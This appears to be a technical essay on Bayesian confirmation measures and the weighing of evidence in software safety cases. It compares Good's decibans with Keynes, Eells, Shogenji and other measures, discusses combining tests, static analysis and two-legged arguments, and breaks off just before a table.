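Keynes uses "weight" differently in "The Weight of Arguments", a chapter of *A Treatise on Probability*, to mean the amount of evidence relevant to an argument's conclusion, whether it supports the conclusion or counts against it. New relevant evidence may raise or lower the probability of the conclusion, but it always increases the weight of the argument.

Keynes gives the example of drawing a ball from an urn. In one case we know the urn contains equal numbers of black and white balls. In another we don't know the proportions, and each ball is as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half in both cases, but the argument for that figure has more weight in the first. He put the distinction metaphorically: probability measures the difference between the favourable and unfavourable evidence, and weight measures their sum.

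Keynes thought that an argument for a claim always has the same weight as the corresponding argument for the counterclaim, because evidence that brings us closer to proving one brings us equally close to disproving the other. His weight therefore doesn't show which of the two the evidence supports. Good's measure shows this by its sign, so evidence worth 5 decibans for a claim is worth −5 for the counterclaim.

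Good was critical of Keynes's notion, which he compared to weighing the documents on which the evidence is printed, but he suggested a way to calculate it. His method adds up the weights of the individual pieces of evidence in decibans, ignoring their signs. If one analysis provides 10 decibans for a claim and an incident report provides 10 against it, the total is 0 on Good's own scale and 20 when the signs are ignored. With no evidence at all, both totals would be 0.

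However, the answer depends on how one divides the evidence. The ten throws of the die total 12 + 6 = 18 decibans when counted one by one, but only 6 when treated as a single piece of evidence. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, writes that there is still no accepted way to formalise Keynes's idea. He defends a proposal by the philosopher Henry Kyburg to measure weight by how imprecise the probability is.

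A confirmation measure doesn't show how much evidence has been collected. A value near zero may mean that nobody has looked, or that people have looked hard and found as much against the claim as for it. The amount of evidence matters to safety engineers because somebody has to decide when to stop collecting it. Keynes raised that problem but found no clear principle for solving it, and he wrote that he "remain[ed] uncertain as to how much importance to attach to" the amount of evidence.

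### The measures for the software tests

With C for a correct system and E for a pass, Bloomfield and Rushby's invented figures are P(C) = 0.9851, P(E|C) = 0.9853, P(E|¬C) = 0.3307 and P(C|E) = 0.9949. The Carnap measure and the likelihood form of Keynes's measure also need the overall probability of passing:

P(E) = 0.9853 × 0.9851 + 0.3307 × 0.0149 = 0.9755

The likelihood ratio is 0.9853/0.3307, or 2.98. Its base-10 logarithm is 0.474, which is 4.7 decibans. The second column of results is for tests that follow a good result on the testability check.

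| | Without the check | After a good result on the check |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 2.98 | 7.46 |
| Good, in decibans | 4.7 | 8.7 |
| Kemeny–Oppenheim | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Shogenji | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Eells | 0.0098 | 0.0095 |
| Carnap | 0.0096 | 0.0094 |
| Keynes, either form | 0.0043 | 0.0042 |

Good's measure shows how well the tests separate correct systems from incorrect ones. If an assessor starts out 50% confident that the system is correct, passing the tests would raise that confidence to 88% with the check, instead of 75% without it. The 8.7 decibans cover only the tests. The good result on the check is also weak evidence that the system is correct, worth about 1.3 decibans, so the check and the tests together provide about 10. The Kemeny–Oppenheim values show the same improvement on a different scale.

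The Eells measure is the change in the assessor's confidence, which here is about one percentage point. Confidence could rise by at most 1.49 points without the check and 1.10 points after it, so the measure falls slightly even though the tests have become much better. Keynes's and Carnap's measures fall for the same reason. An assessor who looked only at these three measures might conclude that the check was a waste of time.

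Shogenji's measure takes account of how little room the probability had to rise. For probabilities close to 1, it nearly equals the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. Without the check, passing the tests cuts the probability that the system is incorrect from 1.49% to 0.51%, which removes about two-thirds of the doubt. With the check, the probability falls from 1.10% to 0.15%, which removes about 87%. This does not settle which measure an assessor should prefer, but the tests are clearly neither worthless nor very strong.

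Good's measure also applies when a system fails the tests. A correct system fails 1.47% of the time and an incorrect one 66.93% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for a failure is 0.022, or −16.6 decibans. Failing is much stronger evidence than passing, because it divides the odds that the system is correct by about 46, while passing only multiplies them by three.

### Why the counterclaim needs its own estimate

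All of the measures take account of the possibility that the claim is false, but in most of them an assessor can easily overlook it. In the likelihood form of Keynes's measure, it is part of P(E), the overall probability of passing. Incorrect systems that pass contribute only half a percentage point to that 97.6%. If every incorrect system passed, P(E) would rise to 98.6%. An assessor could therefore estimate P(E) to within about a percentage point without knowing whether the tests can catch a faulty system.

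To use Good's formula, the assessor has to estimate how often an incorrect system would pass, and an estimate of 33% gives a very different result from one of 100%. The formula is useful mainly because the assessor has to think about the counterclaim to estimate the likelihoods, not because of the number it produces. An assessor who calculates the same value with the odds form needs only a prior and a posterior, and can supply both without imagining a faulty system.

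Rounding the likelihoods is also less of a problem than rounding the prior and posterior. If an assessor rounds the prior and posterior to the nearest percentage point, both become 99%, and the Keynes, Eells and Shogenji measures and the odds form of Good's measure are all zero. Rounding the likelihoods to 0.99 and 0.3 gives 5.2 decibans, close to the original 4.7.

The two likelihoods can be hard to estimate separately. Good observes that in a legal case each may be smaller than 10⁻¹⁰⁰, because any detailed set of facts is extremely improbable in advance. The same is true of the exact contents of a long test log. He suggests that people may find it easier to judge the ratio directly, by asking how many times more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other, though they still have to consider both hypotheses.

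Good also devised an example, retold by Bloomfield and Rushby, in which evidence that fits a claim perfectly counts against it. The claim is that all ravens are black, and we know we live in one of two worlds. The first has 100 black ravens, no other ravens and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. Somebody picks a bird at random, and it is a black raven.

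Picking a black raven is evidence against the claim that all ravens are black, even though it fits the claim. The chance of picking one is about 1 in 10,000 in the first world, where the claim is true, and about 1 in 1,000 in the second, where it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.1, or 10 decibans of evidence against the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that assessors should be sceptical of evidence that merely fits a claim, and may need to collect more to rule out other explanations. In this example, looking at more birds would eventually show whether the world has a hundred ravens or a thousand.

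## Why the measures disagree and how to choose between them

Confirmation measures sometimes disagree about which of two pieces of evidence is stronger. Suppose evidence A raises the probability of one claim from 0.90 to 0.99, and evidence B raises the probability of a different claim from 0.10 to 0.40.

| | A: 0.90 to 0.99 | B: 0.10 to 0.40 | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 11 | 6 | A |
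| Good, in decibans | 10.4 | 7.8 | A |
| Kemeny–Oppenheim | 0.83 | 0.71 | A |
| Shogenji | 0.90 | 0.60 | A |
| Keynes | 0.04 | 0.60 | B |
| Eells | 0.09 | 0.30 | B |

Evidence A cuts the doubt about its claim from 10% to 1%. Evidence B makes its claim four times as probable, though the claim is still more likely false than true. The Keynes and Eells measures favour B because they depend on how far the probability rose, and A's claim, which started at 90%, had little room to rise.

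The measures disagree because the two claims have different priors. Bloomfield and Rushby list three conditions that most confirmation measures meet: the value depends only on the prior and the posterior, it rises with the posterior, and it falls as the prior rises. If two pieces of evidence bear on the same claim with the same prior, every such measure gives the higher value to the evidence that produces the higher posterior. But a safety case contains many claims with different priors, so a team that applies one threshold to all of them needs to know which measure to trust.

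### Conclusions that depend on the measure

Philosophical arguments can also depend on the choice of confirmation measure. In 1999, Branden Fitelson showed that seven well-known arguments about confirmation work with some measures and fail with others, as Brössel recounts in *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux*.

One of these arguments concerns irrelevant additions to a claim. Suppose the claim is that a program has no unreachable code, with a prior probability of 0.5, and a test report has a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. Suppose we then add that the office fire alarm works, which also has a probability of 0.5 and is unrelated to the program. The report still supports the combined claim, because it supports one part of it. Philosophers usually defend this odd result by pointing out that the support is weaker than before. Good's measure does fall, from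 9.5 decibans to 3.9, and the Eells measure falls from 0.4 to 0.2. But Keynes's measure stays at 0.26, because the report is equally probable under both claims, so anyone who relies on that measure cannot use this defence.

Fitelson found that at least one measure, the Eells measure, was compatible with all the arguments he reviewed. Brössel considers nine measures and six requirements drawn from four arguments, and finds that no measure can meet all six requirements because two of them contradict each other. Logicality requires that evidence which proves a claim always receives the maximum value. Continuity requires that if two claims are almost equally probable given the evidence, the more informative one receives the higher value. Seeing that a card is the ace of hearts proves both that it is the ace of hearts and that it is red. Logicality requires these two claims to have the same value,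 but continuity requires the first to have a higher value.

Continuity suits a scientist who is choosing among theories and wants the most informative true one. It is less useful in a safety case, where the argument already determines which claims the evidence must support. Logicality suits the assessor's task better, and only three of the nine measures satisfy it: Good's, Kemeny–Oppenheim and a newer measure called Z.

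### Symmetry between claim and counterclaim

In *Symmetries and Asymmetries in Evidential Support*, Eells and Fitelson (2002) try to rule out some measures with examples that don't presuppose any of them. When someone draws a card at random from a standard deck, learning that it is the seven of spades is conclusive evidence that it is black, but learning that it is not the seven of spades reveals almost nothing about its colour. A good measure should therefore not treat a piece of evidence and its negation as equally strong in opposite directions. Learning that the card is black is also only weak evidence that it is the seven of spades, so a measure should not give the same value when the claim and the evidence swap places.

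Carnap's measure fails both tests and Keynes's fails the second. Under Keynes's measure, "seven of spades" and "black" support each other equally, because each doubles the probability of the other.

Eells and Fitelson also think evidence should support a claim exactly as strongly as it counts against the counterclaim. They have no proof of this, but argue that the two share a fixed amount of belief, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. Of the five measures they examine, only the Eells measure and Good's pass every test. The Kemeny–Oppenheim measure, which they did not examine, also passes.

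This last symmetry matters in a safety case, where one reviewer may ask how well the evidence supports a claim and another how well it rules out the counterclaim. For evidence A, Good's measure gives 10.4 decibans for the claim and −10.4 for the counterclaim. Keynes's gives 0.04 and −1, and Shogenji's gives 0.90 and −1, so with either of these the evidence looks stronger or weaker depending on which question the reviewer asks. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a collection of notes on self-driving vehicles, proposes a symmetrical measure on the grounds that it makes assessors consider both claims and counterclaims and so reduces bias.

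However, we can't use symmetry to decide how to rank evidence A and B, because the Eells measure and Good's measure both satisfy it but rank A and B in opposite orders.

### Measure Z

Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007), in *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, treat support as an extension of logical proof. They first require that evidence which proves a claim always scores higher than evidence which does not. Of the eight measures in their list, only Kemeny–Oppenheim meets this requirement. They then divide each of the other seven by the value it would have if the evidence had proved the claim, or had refuted it where the evidence is unfavourable. All seven turn into the same new measure:

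Z = [P(C|E) − P(C)] / [1 − P(C)] if the evidence is favourable

Z = [P(C|E) − P(C)] / P(C) if it is unfavourable

For favourable evidence, Z is the share of the doubt that the evidence removes. It is 0.90 for evidence A and 0.33 for evidence B, so A is stronger by this measure, as it is by Good's.

Crupi and colleagues also require a measure to have the same symmetries as logic. A card cannot be both an ace and a face card, so each refutes the other. They conclude that when evidence counts against a hypothesis, the hypothesis should count equally against the evidence. The same should not hold for favourable evidence, because a jack must be a face card but a face card need not be a jack. Z is the only one of the nine measures that has all of these symmetries.

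In *A New argument for the Likelihood Ratio Measure of Confirmation*, Glass and McCartney (2015) answer that the likelihood ratio already matches logic in the extreme cases, where evidence proves or refutes a claim, and that this is arguably enough.

Z can also rate a passed test as stronger evidence than a failed one, which is a drawback for safety work. In Bloomfield and Rushby's testing network, Z is 0.66 when a system passes its tests and −0.40 when it fails, whereas Good's measure rates the failure as far stronger evidence than the pass. An engineer who has just watched a trusted system fail will probably find Good's ranking more sensible, since the failure leaves a 41% chance that the system is incorrect, and nobody would put it into service with that risk.

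### Arguments for the likelihood ratio

José Zalabardo argued for the likelihood ratio in 2009, starting with two examples from George Schlesinger. In the first, a type of aircraft has a one in a billion chance of crashing on any flight, until inspectors find a flaw that raises the chance to one in a hundred. In the second, soldiers who land gliders behind enemy lines have a 26% chance of dying, which unusual weather raises to 27%. The inspection seems far stronger evidence of a crash than the weather is of a death, yet the Eells measure is about 0.01 in both cases. The likelihood ratios are about ten million and 1.05. Glass and McCartney point out that Z does worse than the Eells measure here, because it rates the weather as slightly stronger evidence than the inspection.

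These examples are also consistent with Keynes's measure, so Zalabardo needed another argument against it. He proposed that if two pieces of evidence are equally probable given their claims, the one that is less probable given its counterclaim is stronger. Glass and McCartney find this plausible when both pieces bear on the same claim, but less obvious when the claims have different priors. In their example, one claim's probability rises from 2/3 to 76/77 with a likelihood ratio of 38, and another's rises from 1/10 to 19/25 with a likelihood ratio of 28.5. Under Zalabardo's rule, the evidence for the first claim is stronger, although the second claim became 7.6 times as probable and the first only about 1.5 times.

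They therefore restrict the rule to a single piece of evidence that bears on two claims. If the evidence is equally probable given either claim, it should more strongly support the claim whose falsehood would make the evidence less probable. Keynes's measure violates even this weaker rule, as in the fire alarm example.

Roche, in *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure*, replies that the likelihood ratio is a poor measure if "support" means an increase in probability. When evidence proves a claim, the likelihood ratio is infinite whether the claim started at 1% or 99%, though the increase in probability is 99 times as large in the first case. Roche also compares a claim that rises from 1% to 99% with one that rises from about 0.00004% to 1%. The likelihood ratio is 9,801 for the first and about 24,000 for the second, even though the second claim is still almost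 certainly false. This is a serious objection to using the likelihood ratio alone, but it has less force against Bloomfield and Rushby, who also look at the posterior.

Roche thinks that different measures capture different kinds of support and that nobody has to choose just one. Christensen (1999), in *Measuring Confirmation*, makes a similar point by analogy with an interest group's financial support for a politician, which could be described by the number of dollars, the group's share of the politician's funds, or an estimate of how badly the campaign would do without the money. Christensen also gives two examples that favour the Eells measure over Keynes's. Evidence that raises a probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 seems much weaker than evidence that raises one from 0.1 to 0.9, but Keynes's measure gives the first slightly more weight. The likelihood ratios are 10 and 81, so Good's measure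 matches intuition both here and in Schlesinger's examples.

Some statisticians still prefer the ratio of posterior to prior, which is Keynes's measure without the logarithm. Al-Labadi, Alzaatreh and Evans (2023) argue in *How to Measure Statistical Evidence and Its Strength* that this ratio has better properties than the Bayes factor, the statistician's name for a likelihood ratio. They also object to the common practice of judging the strength of evidence by the size of the Bayes factor. If they are right, a threshold in decibans would need further justification.

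### Whether differences in weight mean anything

Good's measure and Kemeny–Oppenheim rank all evidence in the same order, but their numbers mean different things, because equal steps on Good's deciban scale correspond to smaller and smaller steps towards the top of the Kemeny–Oppenheim scale. Vassend argues in *Confirmation and the ordinal equivalence thesis* that anyone who treats such measures as equivalent cannot determine whether evidence substantially favours one hypothesis over another.

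Vassend (2014), in *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity*, asks for which measures the differences between values could be meaningful. People's probabilities are always a little uncertain, and someone who puts the chance of rain at 75% has no good reason to reject 74% or 76%. Vassend argues that an uncertainty of a given size should change the measure by the same amount wherever it occurs on the scale. Otherwise a difference of 0.1 might be significant for one pair of claims and noise for another.

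We still need to define when uncertainties about different probabilities are the same size. Five percentage points is small for a probability of 0.5 but enormous for one of 0.00001. Making the uncertainty proportional to the probability solves that problem, but it gives a claim at 0.99 a larger uncertainty than its counterclaim at 0.01. The two should be equal, because an uncertainty about a claim is also an uncertainty about its counterclaim. Vassend therefore makes the uncertainty in a probability p proportional to p(1 − p), which is the same for both.

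The measure follows with a little calculus. If x is the prior and y the posterior, the measure must change with y at a rate proportional to 1/[y(1 − y)], and the function that does so is the logarithm of the odds, log [y/(1 − y)]. The same holds for x. Since the measure must also be zero when x and y are equal, it has to be

constant × {log [y/(1 − y)] − log [x/(1 − x)]}

This is the odds form of Good's measure. Vassend claims only that no other measure can have meaningful differences, and leaves open whether Good's does.

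The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that uncertainty is proportional to p(1 − p). If the uncertainty were the same number of percentage points everywhere, the same steps would lead to the Eells measure, and if it were proportional to p, to Keynes's. Vassend has good reasons for rejecting both alternatives as an ideal, but real assessors may not match the ideal. To match it, an assessor who is uncertain by five percentage points at 0.5 would have to be uncertain by only 0.2 points at 0.99. If an assessor can't distinguish 0.98 from 0.995 as the posterior for evidence A, its weight could be anywhere from 7.4 to 13.4 decibans. This is another reason to estimate the likelihoods directly when priors are high.

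### Irrelevant evidence and combined claims

Bloomfield and Rushby reject Carnap's measure because people can manipulate it with irrelevant evidence. The measure depends on the probability of the evidence, so adding an unrelated fact that makes the combined evidence less probable lowers the value. In the testing network, passing the tests has a value of 0.0096. If the report also records that a coin landed heads, the value falls to 0.0048.

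The same trick works on unfavorable evidence, which is more worrying. Failing the tests has a value of −0.0096, and a team could bring that close to zero by adding enough irrelevant detail to the failure report. Measures that depend only on the prior and posterior are not affected, because the coin changes neither. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* attributes to Bloomfield and Rushby the finding that all confirmation measures can be written in terms of the prior and posterior alone, but Bloomfield and Rushby explicitly exclude Carnap's.

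Shogenji's requirement concerns claims with two parts that are independent of each other, both before the evidence and given the evidence. If the support for each part is above some level, the support for the combined claim should be above it too, and if the support for each part is below that level, the support for the combined claim should also be below it. All measures that meet Bloomfield and Rushby's three conditions and this requirement rank all evidence in the same order, and Shogenji's measure is one of them.

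With Good's measure, two claims can pass a threshold together that each fails alone. Suppose a piece of evidence raises each of two independent claims from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 9.5 decibans. The probability that both are true rises from 0.25 to 0.81, a gain of 11.1 decibans. With a threshold of 10 decibans, the team would have to reject each claim but could accept both together, although the combination is less probable than either claim. Shogenji's measure avoids this problem because it is 0.85 for each claim and for the combination.

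Bloomfield and Rushby's rule that every part of a combined claim needs its own support closes this loophole. They illustrate the need for it with another card example. Learning that a card is an ace raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts from 1/52 to 1/4, which is about 12 decibans. The ace of hearts is red, but learning that the card is an ace does not support the claim that it is red. In a safety case, the higher claims follow by deduction, so a team that accepted "ace of hearts" would carry the error into them. The rule works with any measure, so a team that follows it has less reason to adopt Shogenji's.

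### Evidence that is already known

All of these measures have trouble with evidence that is already known. If an assessor is certain that the tests passed, the probability of that evidence is 1. The claim's posterior probability then equals its prior, so the evidence seems to have no weight. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby note that teams often write a safety case after the fact, for instance when they reuse a system for a new purpose or buy a component off the shelf. The test results may then be years old, and the assessor's confidence already reflects them.

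One reply is that nobody should be completely certain of anything except logical truths. Christensen explains that this doesn't help much, because the weight of a piece of evidence shrinks towards zero as the assessor becomes more certain of it. For the assessor whose confidence in a system would rise from 50% to 75% if it passed the tests in the testing network, passing has a weight of 4.7 decibans. If this assessor has read the report and is 99% sure that the system passed, their confidence is already at 74%, and becoming certain would add only 0.2 decibans.

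Another reply is that evidence supports a claim if learning it once raised the claim's probability. Christensen objects that how strongly evidence supports a claim then depends on the order of discovery. Someone who wonders whether deer live in a wood finds droppings and becomes almost sure, then finds an antler, which changes their confidence little. The droppings and the antler are equally good evidence of deer, but only the droppings ever raised the probability much. Similarly, a safety team that ran its tests before its static analysis would have to count the analysis as weak evidence.

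A third approach is to ask how probable the claim would have been if the person had not known the evidence. Critics reply that this question may have no single answer. Without the test results, the team might have cancelled the project or run other tests instead.

Christensen considers a different measure, P(C|E) − P(C|¬E), which is the claim's probability if the evidence is true minus its probability if the evidence is false. For the assessor above, it is 0.73 both before and after reading the report. But when there are two pieces of evidence, the measure can understate each of them. Once the person in the wood knows about both the droppings and the antler, neither seems to matter, because the other would be enough to show that there are deer. The measure also treats evidence and its absence as equally strong, and Eells and Fitelson's card example counts against this.

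For safety cases, the third approach is the most practical, particularly with Good's formula. An assessor can study a set of tests to estimate how often a faulty system would pass them, even if the result is already known. The prior is harder to recover, because the assessor has to imagine not knowing how the system performed. A team that hasn't yet run its tests can avoid most of the problem by writing down both likelihoods and the prior first.

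### How people judge support

Bloomfield and Rushby believe that people naturally weigh evidence in a way that resembles a confirmation measure. Katya Tentori and colleagues tested something close to this with two urns. Urn A held 30 black balls and 10 white ones, and urn B held 15 black and 25 white. For each of 26 participants, the experimenters secretly picked an urn at random and drew ten balls without putting any back. After each draw, the participant judged how strongly it counted for or against each urn. For example, a black ball on the first draw is twice as probable from urn A as from urn B, so it provides 3 decibans of evidence for urn A.

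Crupi and colleagues compared the judgements with the values that each measure predicts, and averaged the correlations across participants:

| | Judgements about urn A | Judgements about urn B |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Kemeny–Oppenheim | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Keynes, without the logarithm | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Carnap | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Eells | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Posterior probability | 0.49 | 0.51 |

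Z and Kemeny–Oppenheim predicted the participants' answers much better than the posterior did, so the participants were evidently not just reporting how probable each urn was. The Keynes, Carnap and Eells measures had no statistically reliable advantage over the posterior. Z did not reliably beat Kemeny–Oppenheim for urn A, and its lead for urn B was borderline.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants assessors to judge weight directly. But the participants knew exactly what each urn contained, whereas an assessor rarely knows how often faulty software would pass a test. Crupi and colleagues don't claim that people calculate any of these formulas in their heads, and they call for studies outside the urn setting.

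The experiment also doesn't show whether people answer a question about support when asked about probability, which is how Bloomfield and Rushby explain the Linda problem. Their explanation works with any confirmation measure, because the description of Linda raises the probability that she is a feminist bank teller but not the probability that she is a bank teller.

But in the Linda problem, being a feminist is both well supported by the description and probable in its own right, so people who give the usual answers might be responding to either the support or the probability. An experimenter could test this by replacing "feminist" with a detail that is very probable but unrelated to the description, such as owning an umbrella. If people choose "bank teller and feminist" much more often than "bank teller who owns an umbrella", support is the better explanation. Even then, the answer would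 be a mistake about probability, and an assessor who made the same mistake in a safety case could accept a claim that is probably false.

### Does the choice matter when the evidence is strong?

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the measures rank evidence differently, but expect them to agree in practice because safety cases need strong evidence. Whether they agree depends more on the prior than on the strength of the evidence. Suppose one piece of evidence raises a claim from 0.99 to 0.9999, and another raises a different claim from 0.5 to 0.9. Their likelihood ratios are 101 and 9. Good, Kemeny–Oppenheim, Shogenji and Z all rank the first higher. But the second scores about 40 times as high on the Eells measure and about 60 times as high on Keynes's.

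The four measures that agree here nearly always agree about favourable evidence when priors are high. As the prior approaches 1, Shogenji's measure and Z both approach 1 − 1/(likelihood ratio), which increases with the likelihood ratio, as the other two measures do. Bloomfield and Rushby are therefore roughly right about these four in the situation safety engineers most often face, but they are wrong if the choice includes Keynes or Eells, the two measures they use to introduce the subject.

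Assessors can use several measures to check their estimates against one another, but a decision to accept a claim needs a single measure. The team should name it before the results are in, because otherwise it could pick whichever one put its evidence above the threshold. Good's measure is the strongest candidate because it treats claim and counterclaim alike, is unaffected by irrelevant evidence, and requires an estimate of how often a faulty system would pass. It does not cover the posterior or the support for each part of a combined claim, so the team still has to check those separately.

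## Weighing several pieces of evidence together

A claim in a safety case usually rests on several pieces of evidence. A team may test a program, analyse its code and review its design, and must then decide how strongly the results together support the claim. With Good's measure, the team can add up the decibans from each piece of evidence, but only under a condition that engineering evidence often fails to meet.

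### When weights add

Suppose a team has two pieces of evidence, E1 and E2. If the claim is true, the probability of seeing both is

P(E1∧E2|C) = P(E1|C) × P(E2|C∧E1)

The same holds for the counterclaim, with ¬C in place of C. Dividing one equation by the other gives the likelihood ratio for both pieces together:

[P(E1|C) / P(E1|¬C)] × [P(E2|C∧E1) / P(E2|¬C∧E1)]

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

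weight of both = weight of E1 + weight of E2 given E1

*The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence* (Good, 2003) gives this as the general rule. The last term is the weight E2 adds for someone who already knows E1. It equals the ordinary weight of E2 if E1 and E2 are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false.

At the other extreme, E2 is the same report as E1, so its ratio is 1 and it adds no weight. Good gives the example of a jury, which should not treat the fact that the accused is on trial as evidence of guilt, because the evidence in the trial overlaps with the reasons for the charge. An assessor makes a similar mistake by starting with a high prior because the tests reportedly went well, and then adding the weight of those same tests.

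Independence is hardest to achieve when the claim is false. Good credits Herman Rubin with pointing out that independence usually requires both hypotheses to be "simple", meaning that each fixes the probability of every possible result. "This die shows a six one time in three" is simple, but "this program is faulty" is not, because a program can be faulty in many ways. Suppose correct programs always pass, half of all faulty programs have an obvious fault that every test reveals, and the other half have a subtle fault that each test misses two times in three. A faulty program then passes the first test one time in three, so the likelihood ratio is 3. But any faulty program that has passed must have a subtle fault, so it passes the second test two times in three, and the second ratio is only 1.5. Together the two tests have a ratio of 4.5, instead of the 9 they would have if they were independent,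 although there is nothing wrong with either test.

### Two tests with one oracle

A shared weakness in the tests can reduce the strength of the combined evidence far more. Suppose again that correct systems always pass, and consider 1,000 faulty ones. The oracle is broken for 300 of them and passes everything. It works for the other 700, and each test passes 5% of them. The first test passes 335 faulty systems, so its likelihood ratio is about 3.

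If a second test of the same quality were independent of the first, the two together would have a ratio of 9, or 9.5 decibans. But if both tests use the same oracle, all 300 systems with a broken oracle pass again, along with about 2 of the other 35 faulty systems that passed the first test. Because 90% of the faulty systems that passed the first test also pass the second, the second test has a ratio of only 1.1. The combined ratio is 3.3, or 5.2 decibans. An assessor who began at even odds should therefore be 77% confident, rather than the 90% that independent tests would justify.

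Further tests with this oracle add almost no evidence. The 300 systems with a broken oracle would pass however many tests were run, so the combined ratio can never exceed 1,000/300, or 3.33. If a second team ran the second test with its own oracle, which was broken just as often but independently of the first, the combined ratio would be about 8.9.

### Evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false

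Bloomfield and Rushby use a short derivation to explain why a team should look for different kinds of evidence. They write the probability that the claim is true and both pieces of evidence occur in two ways:

P(C|E2∧E1) × P(E2|E1) × P(E1) = P(E2|C∧E1) × P(C|E1) × P(E1)

Cancelling P(E1) and rearranging gives

P(C|E2∧E1) / P(C|E1) = P(E2|C∧E1) / P(E2|E1)

The left side is the factor by which E2 raises the probability of the claim once E1 is known. The right side is large if E2 is likely when the claim is true but would otherwise be surprising, even after E1. Further successful tests are not surprising after the first, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding a different kind of evidence, such as static analysis.

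For example, an assessor who began at even odds is 75% confident after the first test above. The program has about a 97.5% chance of passing a second test with the same oracle, so a pass raises confidence by a factor of only 1.03, to 77%. Suppose static analysis, which needs no oracle, always gives a correct program a clean report, but gives one to only 20% of the faulty programs that passed the first test. The probability of a clean report is then 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8, so a clean report raises confidence by a factor of 1.25, to 94%.

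This factor is the ratio used in Keynes's measure, so it has little room to rise when confidence is already high. The advice then works better when stated in terms of the counterclaim, which means looking for evidence that would be improbable if E1 had occurred but the claim were false.

In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby also offer a shortcut for combining testing with static analysis by multiplying the doubts. If the assessor has 5% doubt after testing and 10% after static analysis, the combined doubt is 0.5%. They warn that this assumes independence. With 49% confidence from each, the shortcut gives a combined confidence of 74%, but the correct figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

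The shortcut of multiplying the doubts can also count the prior twice. Suppose an assessor was 80% confident before seeing any evidence, and would be 95% confident after the tests alone or 90% after the analysis alone. Even if the two are independent, Bayes' theorem gives 97.7% confidence after both, while multiplying the 5% and 10% doubts leaves 0.5% doubt, or 99.5% confidence.

### Arguments with two legs

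Engineers call an argument that supports one claim in two separate ways a two-legged argument. The safety case for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain had one leg about the quality of the design process and another about the finished product. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) observe that engineers had used such arguments for years without a theory of how much confidence the second leg adds, and they propose one.

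In Bloomfield and Littlewood's model, each leg of the argument has evidence and an assumption. A testing leg, for example, assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, and that the evidence leaves 10% doubt even if the assumption is true. The model cautiously treats the claim as false whenever the assumption is false, so the doubt is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and confidence is 81%. More tests would reduce the doubt left by the evidence, but not the chance that the assumption is false.

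A second testing leg with a different assumption helps if at least one assumption is likely to be true. If r is the probability that both are false, the total doubt is at most r + (1 − r) × 0.1:

| Probability that both assumptions are false | Confidence with two legs |
|---|---|
| 10% (they are always false together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (as if independent) | 89.1% |
| 0% | 90% |

The figures stop at 90% because the model gives no extra credit when both legs are good.

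A different kind of second leg can raise confidence more. Suppose the second leg is a mathematical proof that the software has no faults, and the proof is conclusive unless its assumption is false, which has a 10% chance. The claim is then in doubt only when both the proof and the testing leg fail. If their assumptions are independent, the chance of this is 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.019, so confidence is 98.1%, compared with 81% from testing alone and 90% from the proof alone. If there is instead a 5% chance that both assumptions are false, confidence is 94.5%.

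Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that the assumptions would be independent in practice. A team that finds its tests did not resemble real use has learned that it misunderstood the system, so it should also doubt the specification behind its proof. They point out that even physicists were overconfident about the values of physical constants for more than a century, despite plenty of independent checking in their field.

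### When good news lowers confidence

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) uses a Bayesian belief network to study an argument with two legs, testing and proof. The claim is that the system's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen occasion of use, is no more than 1 in 1,000. The proof shows that the program meets its specification. To be cautious, Littlewood and Wright assume that every program passes the proof if the specification is wrong, and that the test oracle never reports a failure if it is broken.

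In their most encouraging example, either leg alone leaves 12% doubt and the two together leave 4.5%. However, their probabilities make the oracle more likely to be right when the specification is wrong (71%) than when the specification is right (38%). One would expect the opposite, since engineers derive the oracle from the specification. If we reverse the association and change nothing else, their formula gives about 9% doubt for the two legs together. In another of their examples, where the specification and the oracle tend to be wrong together, adding the proof reduces the doubt only from 7.4% to 6.2%.

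Littlewood and Wright then searched numerically for cases in which favourable evidence lowers confidence. In one case, an assessor's confidence in the claim falls from 99.6% to 66.8% after 17,921 tests without a failure, which gives the tests a weight of about −21 decibans.

This happens because the results are too good. The assessor was almost sure that the specification was right and expected the system to fail about once in 2,500 demands. That rate is good enough for the claim, but it would produce about seven failures in 17,921 tests. A run with no failures has less than a 1% chance if the oracle works and is certain if the oracle is broken, so seeing no failures raises the probability of a broken oracle from 0.6% to 47%. In this example, a broken oracle usually goes with a wrong specification, and the assessor expects a system built to a wrong specification to fail about a third of the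 time.

A report of seven failures would have reassured this assessor more than a report of none, because it would have shown that the oracle could detect failures. A team can get the same reassurance more safely by planting known faults in a copy of the software and checking that the oracle reports them.

Favourable results can count against a claim only if they are less probable when the claim is true than when it is false. Littlewood and Wright prove that failure-free tests never lower confidence in the claim that a system is perfect, since a perfect system is certain to pass. Such tests can lower confidence in weaker claims, which a system can satisfy while failing occasionally.

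Their most striking case involves both legs. An assessor starts out 80% confident. A successful proof alone would raise that to 96.6%, and 10,006 failure-free tests alone would raise it to 99.96%, but with both the assessor is only 96.7% confident. Converted into decibans, the results are:

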